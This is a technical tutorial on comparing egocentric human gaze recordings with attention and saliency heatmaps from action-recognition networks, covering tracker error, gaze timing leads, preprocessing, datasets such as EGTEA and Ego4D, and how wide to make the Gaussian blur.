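# Using human gaze to check whether a model attends to where the action happens

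## What is compared, and what the comparison assumes

A gaze check tests a computer vision model by comparing where a person looked during an action with a heatmap of the image regions the model used to recognise the action. Suppose a cook wears a camera and an eye tracker while cutting a tomato, and a neural network later correctly labels the video "cut tomato". The label doesn't show which part of the picture produced it. The network could have used the knife and the tomato, or it could have used the kitchen behind them if the training videos from that kitchen mostly showed people cutting tomatoes. The eye tracker recorded where the cook was looking, so a researcher can check whether the heatmap is highest in the same place.

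Networks do sometimes get by without the obvious evidence. Shiota, Takagi and colleagues (2024), in *Egocentric Action Recognition by Capturing Hand-Object Contact and Object State*, trained a network on videos and action labels alone and drew a heatmap for a clip of someone opening a cabinet. The heatmap did not centre on the person's contact with the cabinet. This is one clip, and they chose it to illustrate the fault that their own method repairs, so it says little about how common the fault is. The region around the gaze point would often have been enough for a human viewer. Li, Liu and Rehg, in *In the Eye of Beholder*, print frames with more than 80% of the pixels missing and only the surroundings of the gaze point left, and "cut tomato" is still easy to recognise. (Readers can try it for themselves on the two examples they print, which is a demonstration and not an experiment.)

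### How an eye tracker produces a gaze point

Most modern eye trackers film the eye. An infrared lamp puts a bright reflection on the cornea, the clear front surface of the eye, while the pupil usually appears as a dark disc against the iris, as *RELAY* explains. Software finds the centre of each in the image. Calibration then links these two positions to positions in the scene. The person looks at several markers whose positions the system knows, and the software fits a formula that turns eye measurements into scene positions. To measure the tracker's inaccuracy, the person looks at more markers, and the software calculates the mean distance between those markers and the tracker's estimates. Hooge, Hessels and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracker calibration*, put this inaccuracy at about 0.5 degrees of visual angle for trackers that rely on the pupil. Part of the error arises because the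 centre of the pupil can shift when the pupil widens or narrows, even if the eye has not turned.

Studies of everyday actions such as cooking use eye trackers worn like glasses, because people can't do these actions with their chin on a laboratory rest. One kind of camera in the tracker films the eye and another films the scene. According to *Synchronizing eye tracking and optical motion capture*, after calibration the system can show the person's gaze as a cross-hair on the scene video, typically 50 or 60 times a second. The scene video is egocentric, meaning that it comes from a camera worn by the person performing the action. Egocentric action recognition is the task of naming what that person is doing.

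Wearable trackers let people move freely, but they are less accurate. *Evaluation of the Wearable Eye Tracker Pupil Labs Neon* gives a mean error of 1.41 degrees for a current device, measured while people looked at targets on a screen. On a chopping board 60 centimetres from the eyes, that is about a centimetre and a half, which is accurate enough to tell whether someone is looking at the tomato or the sink, but not the blade or a fingertip. If the glasses slip, the size of the error depends on the device. *How robust are wearable eye trackers* cites an earlier test in which one tracker stayed within 3 degrees and another was off by more than 10, which is over ten centimetres on the same board.

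The result is a series of gaze points. A gaze point is a pair of coordinates that estimates where in the image a person is looking at one moment. Researchers often turn gaze points into a gaze map, a heatmap made by placing a blur, usually Gaussian, on each gaze point or fixation. For example, in *Can Gaze Inform Egocentric Action Recognition?*, Zhang, Crandall and colleagues (2022) used a blur of 40 pixels around each point.

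Some gaze points are more informative than others because the eyes move in jumps. *Understanding Eye Movement Signal Characteristics Based on Their Dynamical and Fractal Features* gives an average of 200 to 300 milliseconds for a fixation, in which the gaze stays nearly still on one place. It gives 30 to 80 milliseconds for a saccade, the fast movement between fixations, which can reach 500 degrees a second. A person takes in no visual information during a saccade, and a gaze point recorded in the middle of one marks a place the cook's eyes were only passing over. In video at 24 frames a second, an average fixation covers five to seven frames and a saccade one or two. Li and colleagues estimate that saccades make up around 25% of gaze in daily actions.

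Eye-movement researchers don't agree on what fixations and saccades are. When Hessels, Niehorster and colleagues (2018) asked 124 of them, the answers varied even more widely than the definitions in the literature.

### What a model map is

A model map is any heatmap said to show which parts of the input a model attends to or relies on. There are two main ways to get one.

An attention map is made directly from weights inside the network, which is usually a vision transformer. This type of network cuts an image into small square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. At every layer, it updates each list by mixing in information from all the others, and it computes how much weight each of the others gets. These weights are called attention. Many vision transformers also have one extra list, the class token, which corresponds to no patch and gathers information from all of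 them for the final output. The attention map is the class token's weights for the patches, arranged in the same grid as the patches.

It is imprecise to speak of "the" attention map of a model, because each layer computes several sets of weights in parallel, one for each attention head. The largest transformers that Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025) examined in *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers* have 12 layers with six heads each, so one video frame yields 72 attention maps, some of them concentrated on the background.

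A saliency map is calculated after the network has run, to show which regions of the image affected the output. The simplest method, occlusion, covers one patch of the image at a time, runs the network again, and records how far the score for "cut tomato" falls. This is slow because every patch needs its own run. Grad-CAM is much quicker. It takes the grids of features from a late layer, weights each grid by how strongly the score for the label responds to it, adds them up, keeps the positive part and stretches the result over the image. The stretching hides how coarse the map is. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) applied Grad-CAM to a standard network in which the underlying grid is 14 by 14 cells for an image of 448 by 448 pixels, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide.

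In older vision research, "saliency map" can also mean a prediction of where people will look, often based on colour, contrast and motion. Such predictions can be poor in a cluttered kitchen. *Mutual Context Network for Jointly Estimating Egocentric Gaze and Actions* (2019) gives the example of a camera wearer opening a fridge drawer. The wearer's gaze region includes the hand and the drawer, while most of the predicted saliency falls on other conspicuous things that aren't involved in the action.

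A model map's peak is the position of its highest value. The basic measurement in a gaze check is the distance from the gaze point to this peak, called the distance to peak. It can be given in pixels, as a share of the image size, or in degrees of visual angle.

### Why use gaze at all

A model map is compared with gaze because people have rarely marked the true location of the action, which would be the natural thing to compare it with. The dataset that Li and colleagues used, Extended GTEA Gaze+ (EGTEA), contains 29 hours of egocentric video of 32 people preparing meals. Its annotations name 10,321 actions with an average length of 3.2 seconds, or roughly 790,000 frames at 24 frames a second. To record fully where each action happens, someone would have to draw a box or an outline (a mask) around the objects involved, such as a knife and a tomato, in every frame. The gaze data already exist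 because the tracker recorded them while the people were cooking, although Zhang and colleagues found that some frames have no valid gaze point.

So gaze serves as a proxy ground truth, a measurable quantity that researchers use as the correct answer because nobody recorded the one they care about.

Gaze costs almost nothing to use when a dataset already includes it, but collecting it for a new dataset may be expensive. Stefani and colleagues note that eye-tracking equipment is expensive and free datasets are scarce. *Teacher Generated Spatial Attention Labels Boost Robustness and Accuracy of Contrastive Models* (2023) treats large-scale collection of human attention data as so costly that it trains a model to produce imitation labels. No one can recover the wearer's gaze for a video shot without a tracker. Meanwhile, the alternative to gaze has become easier. *GazeFlow* (2026) uses an off-the-shelf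 program to outline the hands and the object in use, with no human annotator. These outlines have their own errors, but they weaken the argument that gaze is the only practical option.

### Three uses of gaze, and the one that counts as a check

Gaze turns up in research on action video in several roles, and only one of them amounts to a check on the model.

Some researchers treat gaze as a target to predict. In *GazeFlow*, for example, a network takes egocentric video as input and predicts where the wearer looks. The closeness of its predictions to the recorded gaze measures how well it does that task, but is not evidence about how another network recognises actions.

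Others use gaze as a training signal. The network of Li and colleagues predicts a map of likely gaze positions and uses it to weight the image features from which it classifies the action. Training penalizes both wrong action labels and maps that depart from the recorded gaze. After training, the network needs only the video. *Gaze-Regularized VLMs for Ego-Centric Behavior Understanding* (2026) applies the same general idea to vision-language models. Because such networks are trained to match gaze, a map that peaks near the gaze point on new clips shows that the training worked on those clips. It cannot show where the network would have found evidence for the action without gaze training.

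The remaining use of gaze is as a held-out reference for a model that never received gaze data in any form. Stefani and colleagues define the agreement between model and people as the average of S(M, G) over all images, where M is the model's map of an image, G is the gaze map of the same image, and S measures the similarity between the two. G is not part of the training objective, so any agreement must have come from learning the task itself. They trained their networks only to classify birds, chest X-rays and facial expressions, and compared the maps with gaze afterwards. Yamamoto and colleagues did the same with video. They took the peak of each head's attention map in transformers trained without gaze, and measured its distance from the gaze of people watching film and television clips.

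Neither study covers the cook and the tomato. The first uses still images, and the second tracked the eyes of people who were watching the action, not performing it. Zhang and colleagues come closer because they use EGTEA. They first gave the network gaze as an extra input for classifying actions, and found no gain in accuracy. (*G3Ego* (Haralović, Ramakrishnan and Talavera Martinez, 2026) instead uses gaze to discard irrelevant objects before the network classifies the action.) To find out why, Zhang and colleagues compared the recorded gaze points with attention maps they had derived as optimal for recognising the actions, and found that the two hardly overlapped.

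### The four assumptions

A researcher needs four assumptions to conclude from a peak near the gaze point that the model used the right part of the image. If any one of them fails, the distance can be large even when nothing is wrong with the model. Whether a large distance counts against the network, the gaze data or the maps therefore depends on which assumptions one accepts.

1. The gaze point shows what the person attends to. *EgoEverything* (2026) describes the usual picture, in which attention is a spotlight and the gaze location approximates its centre. But a cook can keep their eyes on the tomato while their mind is on a pan at the edge of view. Min and Corso (2021), in *Integrating human gaze into attention for egocentric activity recognition*, call it unclear when and how closely gaze goes with visual attention.

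2. What the person attends to is where the action happens. This can fail through timing, because people look ahead to what they will do next. As the knife goes through the last slice, the cook may already be looking at the bowl.

3. A model that recognises the action properly should rely on that place. It may have good evidence elsewhere. The rocking of the forearm might identify cutting quite reliably, in which case a model that used it would be right for a sound reason and still fail the check. The small overlap that Zhang and colleagues found could have such a cause.

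4. The model map shows what the model relies on. The technical word is faithfulness, the degree to which a model map shows what the model's output depends on. An attention head can put its weight on a place without contributing to the answer. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared human gaze with attention heads in 17 models, on sequences of symbols instead of images. Heads of one family resembled human gaze in every model, and they were not the heads that did the computing.

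## Checking that gaze marks the place of the action

The first two assumptions are that people attend to the place they look at, and that the action happens there. The best evidence comes from people doing chores. Around 2000, Michael Land and Mary Hayhoe led separate studies in which people made tea or sandwiches while a tracker recorded their gaze. *Just-in-time* (Keshava, Nosrat Nezami and colleagues, 2024) reports that both studies found nearly every fixation was on something the task required. Land and Hayhoe sorted these fixations by purpose. People look at an object to locate it, to direct a hand towards it, to guide one object against another (the eyes go back and forth between knife, bread and butter), or to check whether a step is finished. In all but the first case, people look at the action or the place where it is about to start, whereas someone locating the salt may look at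 much of the shelf.

Tea-making is a habit with a fixed order of steps, so Keshava and colleagues tested a task that people had to plan as they went. In virtual reality, volunteers sorted 16 objects on a large shelf by colour, by shape or by both. The analysis covered 12,403 grasps by 48 people. People still looked at each target shortly before they needed it. When the sorting rule was harder, the average time between putting one object down and picking up the next rose from 2.1 to 4.1 seconds, and a larger share of their gaze went to searching. Gaze between actions is therefore a poorer guide to the place of the action than gaze during actions.

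*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Li, Liu and Rehg, 2020), the journal version of the paper, makes the stronger claim that gaze is an index to the regions of the video that define the action. It supports this with the pair of cropped frames, which leave 20% of the picture visible. In a frame of 1280 by 960 pixels, a circle of that area has a radius of about 280 pixels, or 13 degrees of visual angle with their camera. At 60 centimetres from the eyes, that radius is 14 centimetres, enough for the circle to take in the tomato, the knife and both hands. The frames show that the action was somewhere near the gaze point, but a gaze check that measures distance to a single peak needs a stronger claim than that.

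In *Digging Deeper into Egocentric Gaze Prediction*, Tavakoli, Rahtu and colleagues (2019) outlined the hands in four videos of people making sandwiches and scored how well the outlines predicted gaze, on a scale where zero is chance. The scores ran from -0.22 to -0.37, so gaze landed on the hands less often than randomly placed points would have. They then asked five people to click where they thought the camera wearer was looking while handling objects. A heatmap of the clicks averaged 2.6 on the same scale, and scored higher when both hands were in view (3.08) than when neither was (1.82). Tavakoli and colleagues conclude that gaze goes to the manipulation point, where hand and object meet. This evidence is indirect, since the five people were guessing gaze and not marking contact.

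 The practical lesson is that a researcher should test gaze against the object in use, and not against the hand alone.

### How far gaze runs ahead of the hand

Tavakoli and colleagues also note that gaze stays at the manipulation point only while a person plans and starts a grasp. Once they are holding the object, their eyes move to where it is going. Gaze can then mark a correct location for the action but at the wrong time.

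Keshava and colleagues found that in habitual tasks, gaze usually reaches an object about 600 milliseconds before the hand starts to handle it. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026) found much longer leads in *Gaze Prompts*, where they recorded people operating a two-armed robot. The operator wore a virtual-reality headset with a built-in eye tracker, saw through a camera on the robot's head and moved the arms with hand controllers. The researchers collected 200 demonstrations of each of six tasks, but the figures for grasping and releasing come from only one task, clearing a table. Over more than 1,000 grasps and releases, gaze settled near the next object a median of 1,667 milliseconds before the gripper closed. It settled near the spot where the object would be put down a median of 933 milliseconds before the gripper opened, before the object had arrived there.

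In another task, the robot had to catch a rolling ball. The operator's gaze settled near the ball's arrival point an average of 949 milliseconds before the arm began to move, and the ball arrived about 541 milliseconds after the arm started. The operator was therefore looking near that point for nearly a second and a half before anything happened there.

These leads come from one robot and one recording set-up. A remote-controlled gripper probably takes longer to arrive than a person's own hand, which would lengthen the lead, so 1,667 milliseconds is a poor estimate of a cook's lead.

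The lead also varies within a single kitchen study. In *Cognitive load affects gaze dynamics during real-world tasks*, Martinez-Cedillo, Gavrila and colleagues (2025) had people make tea and sandwiches while counting backwards. When people poured the water and added the milk for the tea, their eyes led the hand by an average of 0.18 seconds if they were counting in ones and 0.08 seconds if they were counting in threes. There were only ten people in each condition. The spread was wide: most fixations came about half a second ahead of the hand, a few came one or two seconds ahead, and some came after it. The review *Mechanisms of Visuomotor Interception* also describes a lead that varies, with gaze staying closer to a moving target when the target's path is uncertain.

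Some early glances are unrelated to the current reach. In a look-ahead fixation, a person looks at an object they will need later, then looks elsewhere before reaching for it. *Look-ahead fixations during visuomotor behavior* (Sullivan, Ludwig and colleagues, 2021) cites a model-building study in which these made up about 20% of fixations, and another in which people washing their hands made nearly three times as many as people filling a cup. In the paper's own study, 23 people put up a tent. Only 35% of the look-ahead fixations came within ten seconds of the person handling the object, and a quarter came more than 100 seconds before. Only 47% were on objects relevant to the current step. A correction of a second or two cannot line up such fixations with the action.

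### How a lead makes a correct model look wrong

Suppose a video at 24 frames a second shows a cook using a tomato for two seconds and then a bowl for two seconds, before turning to the tap. The camera is still, and the model is perfect, meaning its map always peaks on the object the cook is using. The cook's gaze moves to each object 600 milliseconds, or 14 frames, before the cook starts using it.

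| Frames | Object in use and model's peak | Gaze in the same frame | Gaze 14 frames earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–14 | tomato | tomato | before the clip |
| 15–34 | tomato | tomato | tomato |
| 35–48 | tomato | bowl | tomato |
| 49–82 | bowl | bowl | bowl |
| 83–96 | bowl | tap | bowl |

Even if the model made no mistakes, a frame-by-frame comparison counts its peak as misplaced in 28 of the 96 frames, or 29%. If each object is 600 pixels from the next, the average distance to peak is 175 pixels. The share of misses is higher for short actions, reaching 14 in every 24 frames if the cook uses each object for only one second.

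Comparing the model's map with the gaze from 14 frames earlier removes all of these errors. In real data the right shift is unknown, so the researcher runs a lag search, trying a range of shifts, say from zero to two seconds, and keeping the one with the smallest average distance. This distance should be measured from the gaze to the annotated object, because using the model's peak instead would select the shift that makes the model look best. Grasping and releasing may also need different shifts, as they would in the robot data of Zhou and colleagues.

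A time window works better when the lead varies. For each frame, the researcher takes the gaze point closest to the model's peak from those recorded in the preceding second. This also makes it easier for a wrong model to score hits. In the example, a model whose peak stayed on the tomato after the cook had moved to the bowl would still score hits for another ten frames. The researcher must therefore apply the same window to any control, such as gaze from an unrelated video.

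In egocentric video, the camera turns with the head, so the pixel where the gaze landed 14 frames ago may now show a wall. The researcher has to follow the spot through the frames in between, or identify the object the person was looking at and find it in the current frame.

### The performer's gaze and a viewer's gaze

Someone watching a video of a cook doesn't know what the cook will reach for next, so the viewer's gaze lags behind the cook's. Boujut, Buso and colleagues (2013) measured this lag in *Egocentric vision IT technologies for Alzheimer disease assessment and studies*. They took 17 egocentric videos of people preparing a meal, which came with the performers' gaze, and recorded the gaze of 22 people watching the videos. They turned both into gaze maps and compared them at different time shifts. The maps agreed best when the researchers moved the viewers' maps about ten frames earlier,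 or 667 milliseconds at 15 frames a second. A manual check on eight of the videos gave about eight frames, or 533 milliseconds. Both are close to the half-second the team expected from earlier work on eye and hand.

If performers look about 600 milliseconds before the hand acts and viewers look about 667 milliseconds after performers, viewers look at roughly the moment of the action. This is only a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different people and different tasks, but it suggests that a viewer's gaze needs little or no correction for timing, whereas a performer's does. Like the network, a viewer also sees only the video, so the viewer's gaze is arguably the fairer reference for testing how a network recognises an action. The performer's gaze shows what someone needed to see to do the action, which may differ from what someone else needs to see to recognise it.

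Viewers are useful as a reference only if they look at the same things. Mathe and Sminchisescu (2013), in *Actions in the Eye*, recorded 16 people watching clips from Hollywood films and sports broadcasts. To measure agreement, they made a gaze map from all but one of the viewers and tested how well it predicted where the remaining viewer looked in the same frame. Their score is the chance that the place where that viewer looked has a higher value on the map than a random place, so 50% means no agreement. The score was 94.8% for the films and 93.2% for the sports clips.

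Part of this agreement has nothing to do with the action. Gaze maps from an unrelated video still scored 72.3% for the films and 69.2% for sports, because people tend to look at the middle of the screen and camera crews tend to put the action there. Still, the gap between 72.3% and 94.8% is large, and agreement was high for every kind of action in the films, from eating (93.0%) to fighting (96.1%). People almost always looked at objects, people or parts of them. No camera crew frames the shots in a cooking video from a head camera, so agreement may not be as high there.

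Twelve of the 16 viewers were asked to name the action, which gave them a reason to look at it, and the other four simply watched. Mathe and Sminchisescu were surprised to find that none of the four looked at significantly different places from the group with the task. They draw no firm conclusion. Four people is a small sample, and a person who watches a film for no particular reason probably follows the action anyway. A task that draws attention away from the action, such as judging the furniture, would be a harder test. Gaze from people who were just watching may be good enough for film clips, but the experiment doesn't justify using gaze from people who were doing some other task.

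### When attention and gaze come apart

People can attend to something without looking at it. Min and Corso cite laboratory studies of this effect and argue that it makes recorded gaze an unreliable guide to attention in egocentric video. They show clips labelled "mix pasta" and "move around bacon" in which the gaze points lie on the background rather than the pan.

Min and Corso also tested versions of their network on EGTEA. One version used the recorded gaze to weight the image features, in training and in testing. Another learned to predict gaze and used its predictions. The version with recorded gaze reached an average accuracy of 59.56% across the action classes, against 62.84% for the version with predicted gaze. They think the reason is probably that some recorded gaze points do not match what the person was attending to.

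The result fits Min and Corso's explanation, but it also fits others. Tracker error, saccades, or gaze leading the action by half a second would also make the recorded gaze a worse guide to where the action is. The predicted gaze also had an advantage, because the network learned it together with the action labels and could move it wherever that helped classification. Min and Corso did not measure the cooks' attention, but inferred that it was on the pan because the action was there. Their clips do show that gaze sometimes misses the action, whatever the cause.

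Peripheral vision is one likely cause. A practised cook can hold a tomato steady or stir a pan without looking straight at it, and Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that some steps of a task may not need sharp central vision. The cook can then look at the next object while still stirring. If a model's map peaks on the pan in such a frame, the distance to peak is large even though the model has correctly marked where the action happens.

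People can also look away from the action when they are waiting, such as for a kettle to boil, or when they are distracted. In a study by Martinez-Cedillo and colleagues, people making tea looked at irrelevant things, including the walls and ceiling, more often when they counted in threes than in ones. Trimming each clip to the start and end of the action removes much of the waiting, but not the distraction.

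Li and colleagues share Min and Corso's doubt. Even after they set saccades aside, they say it is unclear which of the remaining fixations have a meaningful connection to the action. A gaze check can work without settling what the person was attending to, because a researcher can count how often the gaze point falls on the place of the action. If it falls on the tomato in nine frames out of ten while the cook is cutting it, then gaze marks the place of the action, even if the cook was thinking about the pan.

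### Testing gaze on a labelled sample

The count needs a sample of frames in which someone has outlined the object in use. EGTEA has hand outlines in 13,847 frames, sampled every five seconds, but no boxes around objects. Gaze rarely landed on the hands in the videos of Tavakoli and colleagues, so checking gaze against hand outlines alone could make good gaze data look useless.

The count should also be separate for each phase of an action. *Gaze and Movement Assessment (GaMA)* reports a task in which people at two sites moved a box of pasta. During the first movement at the original site, the share of fixation on the current target was 43% during the reach, 83% during the grasp, 75% while the box was moving and 72% during the release. The second site gave similar figures. In the second movement, however, the share during the reach was 78%. A researcher therefore can't assume that a figure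 for reaching applies to another task, or even to another step of the same task.

A workable procedure is as follows.

1. Choose clips of each action from several different people. EGTEA has 106 actions but only 19 verbs, so grouping by verb keeps the work manageable. Twenty clips for each verb, with three frames from each of four phases, comes to 4,560 frames at most.

2. Mark when the hand touches the object and when it lets go, and use these times to divide the clip into reach, grasp, transport and release. Actions such as cutting or stirring need a phase for the work itself.

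3. In each sampled frame, outline the hand, the object in use and the next object or destination separately. A tool counts as an object in use, because people look back and forth between the knife and what they are cutting.

4. Count how often the gaze point falls inside each outline, after widening the outlines by the tracker's error. Leave out saccades and frames without valid gaze. Do the same with gaze from unrelated clips to see how many hits would occur by chance.

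5. Repeat the count with the gaze shifted in time. If hits on the object in use rise sharply at some shift, the problem was the lead, and that shift can be fixed for the rest of the data. If no shift helps, gaze doesn't mark the place of that action.

The outlines for the next object help to explain a low count. Gaze that misses the tomato but lands on the bowl has already moved to the next object. If it lands on neither, the person may be looking around idly, or the tracker may be inaccurate.

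Frames from one clip resemble each other, so the precision of the estimate depends on the number of clips. If each of 20 clips counts as one hit or miss, a hit rate of 80% has a standard error of about nine percentage points. Twenty clips are therefore enough to distinguish 80% from 40%, but not from 70%.

There is no agreed threshold for how high the share must be. Computing the distance from the gaze point to the centre of the annotated object helps, because it is roughly the distance to peak that a perfect model would get. If this is 150 pixels for "open fridge", a score of 160 pixels on that action is not evidence of a fault in the model. If the distance for an action or phase is as large as it is for gaze from unrelated clips, the researcher should leave that action or phase out of the gaze check and compare the model's map with outlined objects instead.

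## Preparing the gaze data

An eye tracker outputs a long list of times and positions, and many of the entries don't show where anyone was looking. Li and colleagues report that in EGTEA, the tracker maker's software labelled only 53.6% of about 3 million gaze points as fixations. Another 26.1% were saccades, the software could not classify 17.0%, and the tracker had lost the eye in the remaining 3.3%. If a researcher compares a model's map with every entry, the reference is wrong or missing for at least 29% of them.

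### Choosing a dataset

Egocentric datasets have one observer per frame, because only one person wore the camera. Datasets of people watching a screen can have many.

| Dataset | Size | Tracker | People per frame | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGTEA Gaze+ | 28 hours, 32 people | SMI glasses; gaze at 30 Hz, video at 24 frames a second | 1 | Cooked |
| Ego4D, gaze part | 31 hours, 80 people | Wearable tracker; video at 30 frames a second | 1 | Took part in social situations |
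| Hollywood-2 and UCF Sports gaze | 497,107 frames | SMI tower with chin rest; gaze at 500 Hz | 16 | Watched film and sports clips |
| EgoCampus | 32 hours, 82 people | Project Aria glasses; gaze and video at 30 Hz | 1 | Walked outdoors |

EGTEA is the best suited dataset for checking action recognition because it has gaze and action labels for the same video. However, everyone cooked in the same kitchen, so good agreement with gaze there may not carry over to other kitchens. EGTEA also contains all of GTEA Gaze+, an older dataset whose 37 videos Huang, Cai and colleagues (2018) used in *Predicting Gaze in Egocentric Video by Learning Task-dependent Attention Transition*. Because of this overlap, checking a model on both datasets does not amount to two independent tests.

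Ego4D contains about 3,600 hours of egocentric video, but only a small part has gaze data. *In the Eye of Transformer* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports 27 videos totaling 31 hours. Other papers give 33 or 45 hours, so researchers should report the number of clips they used. The people in these videos often interact with each other, and during a conversation there may be no object in use for the model to find.

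The film and sports recordings are the most precise of the four. Mathe and Sminchisescu had viewers rest their chins 60 centimetres from the screen, and discarded any block of recordings that ended with the tracker off by more than 0.75 degrees.

*EgoCampus* (John, Kesari and colleagues, 2025) introduces a newer dataset, recorded from people walking 25 routes across a university campus. Pedestrians rarely handle anything, so the data are of little use for testing whether a model attends to the object being handled. The paper also lists other gaze datasets, of which Ego-Exo4D is by far the largest, with 1,286 hours from 740 people. However, *GazeFlow*, from September 2026, tests only on EGTEA and Ego4D, so results on those two are the easiest to compare with published work.

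### Removing blinks, lost samples and saccades

During a blink the eyelid covers the pupil, and the tracker records either nothing or a false position. Some files store a missing position as two zeros, which a program that doesn't check for them will treat as the top left corner of the image. Deleting these entries is safer than filling the gap with a straight line between the neighbouring points, because the eyes may have jumped to something else in the meantime. EGTEA also has some black frames, which Li and colleagues put in place of images that could identify a participant, and these have to be deleted too.

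The usual way to find saccades is to calculate how fast the gaze moved, in degrees per second, between consecutive samples and label the movement a saccade if it was faster than a set threshold. This works well in the laboratory, where a saccade covers 15 to 40 samples at 500 samples a second. At EGTEA's 30 samples a second, it covers only one or two, so it is sensible to drop the samples on either side of a saccade as well.

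Ego4D has no labels for fixations and saccades, so Lai and colleagues measured how far the gaze point moved between adjacent frames and treated anything above 40 as a saccade. They give no unit, but presumably mean pixels. The eye speed that a pixel threshold corresponds to depends on the video's size and frame rate. In EGTEA's full-size frames, 40 pixels is about 1.9 degrees, or 45 degrees a second. If the video is shrunk to half its width, 40 pixels is 90 degrees a second, and saccades slower than that will be counted as fixations.

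The exact threshold isn't very important, because most movements are either very small or quite large. In the half-size EGTEA video that *GazeFlow* uses, the median movement between frames is 4 pixels, but a few long jumps raise the mean to 12.5.

Head movement is harder to deal with. If the cook turns their head while watching the tomato, the tomato and the gaze point move across the image together, and a threshold on image distance labels the steady look as a saccade. John and colleagues found rapid head turns in about 12.5% of their walking data. A researcher can estimate the camera's movement from the video, or from motion sensors if the glasses have them, and subtract it before applying the threshold.

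EGTEA's software could not classify the remaining 17%, and there is no good general rule for handling these. The simplest course is to run the whole check with and without them and distrust any result that changes. The share of discarded frames should also be reported for each action, since an action with a lot of looking around will lose more frames than one in which the cook keeps looking at a knife.

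### Matching gaze points to frames and pixels

The gaze data and the video often run at different rates, so a program should pair frames with gaze points by time, not by index. In an EGTEA video, the thousandth frame comes at 41.7 seconds, but the thousandth gaze point comes at 33.3 seconds, when the cook may have been at the fridge. John and colleagues give each frame the gaze point with the nearest timestamp. At 30 gaze points a second, that point is at most 17 milliseconds from the frame.

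A laboratory tracker produces many samples per frame, about 20 at 500 Hz. The median position of the fixation samples is a reasonable choice for the frame's gaze point, because one stray sample hardly moves it. Pairing by time synchronises the two recordings, but correcting for gaze running ahead of the hand requires the lag search.

The next step is to convert the gaze point into the coordinates of the picture that the model received, which is rarely the full frame. Lai and colleagues shrink each frame to a height of 256 pixels and then crop it around the centre. For a frame of 1280 by 960 pixels and a square crop, the conversion is:

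1. Multiply both coordinates by 256/960. A gaze point at (900, 480) moves to (240, 128).
2. The shrunken frame is 341 pixels wide, so the crop removes about 43 pixels from each side. Subtract 43 from the horizontal coordinate, which gives (197, 128).

The crop removes a quarter of the original frame, 160 pixels from the left edge and 160 from the right. The model never receives these strips, so it could not have put its peak there. Frames where the cook looked at something in the strips should not count as misses, but their number is worth reporting.

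Li and colleagues give the height of EGTEA's frames as 920 pixels in their text and 960 in a table, so the frame size is best read from the video files. When viewers watch the video on a screen, the researcher also has to subtract any empty border around it, because the tracker measures positions on the screen rather than in the video.

### The smallest distance that means anything

Li and colleagues call EGTEA's tracking error small but "non-negligible" and give no figure in degrees. The 1.41 degrees measured for the Pupil Labs Neon is a reasonable stand-in, although the Neon is a newer device. EGTEA's camera covers 60 degrees across 1,280 pixels, or about 21 pixels per degree, so an error of 1.41 degrees is about 30 pixels.

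A distance to peak below 30 pixels in a single frame therefore can't be distinguished from zero. If the glasses slip and the error grows to 3 degrees, the limit rises to 64 pixels, and at 10 degrees it is more than 210. Lai and colleagues downscale their frames, which reduces the 30-pixel limit to 8, so a distance in pixels means very little without the image size.

Averaging over thousands of frames reduces gaze errors that point in random directions. If the glasses slip, however, every gaze point can shift the same way for the rest of the session, and averaging won't remove that shift.

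Researchers can check for such shifts in EGTEA using its most common action, "read recipe", which has 752 instances, or nearly nine per session. People have to look at the page to read it. If the gaze points in one session consistently fall to the left of the page during reading, the tracker was probably off, and the researcher can correct the session or leave it out. Because the page is fairly large, this check will reveal an error of several degrees but not an error of one degree.

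### Points or maps

With one observer, a gaze map is the gaze point blurred, so it adds no information about location. The distance to peak should therefore be measured from the gaze point. The map is needed only for scores that compare two whole heatmaps.

Even a perfectly measured gaze point is only one of several places the person might have looked. *GazeFlow* points out that the same person viewing the same scene twice will not repeat exactly the same gaze path. With one observer, we can't tell from a single frame whether the cook had to look at the tomato or could equally well have looked at the knife.

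A gaze map from 16 observers shows when they looked at different places. If ten people looked at a face and six at a gun, the map has two peaks. The average of the 16 positions could fall on the wall between them, where nobody looked. It is better to measure the distance from the model's peak to each person's gaze point and then average the distances, or to use the highest peak of the gaze map.

### How wide the blur should be

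Researchers usually base the width of the blur on the size of the fovea, the small area of the retina with the sharpest vision. It covers about 2 degrees of the visual field. Rong, Xu and colleagues (2021) did this in *Human Attention in Fine-grained Classification*. Their dataset, CUB-GHA, contains gaze data from 25 people who looked at photographs of 200 kinds of birds. Five people viewed each of the 11,788 photographs.

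The viewers sat about 60 centimetres from a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels. At that distance, 2 degrees covers

600 mm × tan(2°) ≈ 21 mm

on the screen. Rong and colleagues set the blur to 75 pixels, which implies about 3.6 pixels per millimetre and a screen some 54 centimetres wide, the size of an ordinary 24-inch monitor. They placed a Gaussian of this width on each fixation and weighted it by how long the fixation lasted.

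The Gaussian has a standard deviation of 75 pixels, which is the distance from its centre at which its height has fallen to 61% of the peak. The blur is considerably wider than the fovea. The fovea is about 2 degrees across, whereas a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 degrees is 4.7 degrees wide at half its height. Halving the standard deviation would match the fovea more closely and would also be defensible.

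Changing the width has a large effect:

| Standard deviation | Width at half height | Share of the screen above half height | Height of the peak | Two equal fixations merge if they are within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5 pixels (1°) | 88 pixels | 0.3% | 4 times as high | 75 pixels |
| 75 pixels (2°) | 177 pixels | 1.2% | as in CUB-GHA | 150 pixels |
| 150 pixels (4°) | 353 pixels | 4.7% | a quarter as high | 300 pixels |

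The last column matters most for a gaze check. Suppose a viewer looks equally long at a bird's beak and at a patch on its wing, 200 pixels away. With a 75-pixel blur, the map has a peak at each spot. With a 150-pixel blur, it has a single peak halfway between them, on a part of the bird the viewer may never have looked at. A wide blur also favors a vague model map, because the two maps will overlap even if the model attends to roughly the right region for the wrong reason.

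The blur can also represent tracking error. Li and colleagues based the standard deviation on the average error of modern trackers when they trained their network. At 1.41 degrees, the standard deviation would be 30 pixels in EGTEA, compared with 43 pixels at the 2 degrees used by Rong and colleagues. Both choices are defensible, so the researcher should repeat the comparison at half and double the chosen width and report whether the ranking of models changes.

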